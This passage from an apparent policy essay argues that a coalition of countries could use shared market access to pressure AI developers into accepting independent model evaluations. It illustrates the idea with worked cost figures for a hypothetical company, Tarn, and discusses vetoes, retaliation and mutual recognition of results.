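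A government's power to block an evaluation could be narrower than a veto. Any member might be able to refer a model and start basic tests, while the developer's government could refuse only the most sensitive steps, such as access to weights that its army also uses. It would then have to offer a substitute, as under the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China might accept this if each wanted to learn more about the other's models. The Straits Times reported that, the day before the Finnish and Norwegian launch, senior officials from the two countries pledged further talks on AI safety. But neither government has offered to let the other test its developers' models.

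A coalition would also have conflicts of interest, although smaller ones. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has invested state-backed money in American developers, and several signatories want those companies to build data centres on their territory. A coalition that tested only foreign companies would also be open to accusations of protectionism, so it would need to apply the same rules to its members' own developers.

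### Market access as leverage

Developers want to sell to the coalition's members, and this incentive is the best answer to the access problem. The EU's AI Act already relies on it, and other countries could pass similar laws and agree to act on the same referrals.

A company is less likely to refuse an evaluation if countries demand it together. Suppose Tarn makes $40 million a year in profit in each of ten countries. An evaluation would cost it $5 million, and it sees a 10% chance that the evaluators will find a fault that costs $1 billion to fix, so the expected cost of allowing the evaluation is $105 million. If one country demands it, Tarn would lose less over the following year by leaving that market, which would cost it $40 million. If all ten demand it together, leaving would cost $400 million, so Tarn stays and allows the evaluation.

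The threat of losing market access is weakest against a developer that knows it has something serious to hide. On the same figures, if Tarn already knows about the fault, an evaluation will cost it $1.005 billion, and it would rather leave all ten countries. Its departure would still give customers in those countries some protection, and would give other governments reason to ask why it had left.

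Unreleased models are another difficulty, since the developer isn't selling them. A coalition could deal with this by attaching the condition to the company, so that Tarn could sell any model in the ten countries only if it let evaluators examine its internal models as well. Tarn would resist this harder than a test of one product. Developers that give their models away, as many Chinese developers do, are harder to influence, because people can download the weights whatever the law is. The coalition could forbid its own companies to use an unevaluated model, but criminals would ignore the ban.

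The developer's government can also retaliate, for example with tariffs, or forbid the company to comply. The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 would have applied to foreign evaluators as well. A company given conflicting orders would probably obey its own government and leave the foreign market. The coalition could reduce this risk by accepting evaluations done by approved American assessors in the United States, provided that the coalition chose the assessors and set the questions. The US government could still forbid the tests, but it would find it harder to argue that it was only keeping secrets from foreigners.

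The threat to close a market must also be credible. Hospitals, companies and ministries in the coalition use American models, and some rely on them to defend their networks, so withdrawing a model overnight could hurt them more than it would hurt the developer. The coalition could instead start with penalties it would be willing to impose, such as fines, a ban on new government contracts or a delay to the next release, and reserve full exclusion for a model it had good reason to think dangerous.

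For evaluations, starting with a coalition therefore looks more promising than waiting for the United States and China to agree, as long as the coalition includes the EU or another market of similar weight. The twenty countries and the Commission that launched the call would have that weight if they turned their request into law. They could attract later members by recognising each other's results. If each evaluation cost $5 million, a developer would spend $100 million on separate evaluations in 20 countries, but $5 million on one that all 20 accepted. The developer's government would then have a commercial reason to join and help set the rules.

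A government that joined late might still ask for a veto. The founders could make a veto harder to obtain by writing the referral rule into the treaty and requiring every member's consent to change it. They would have to get the rule right at the start, because a single member could block any later improvement.
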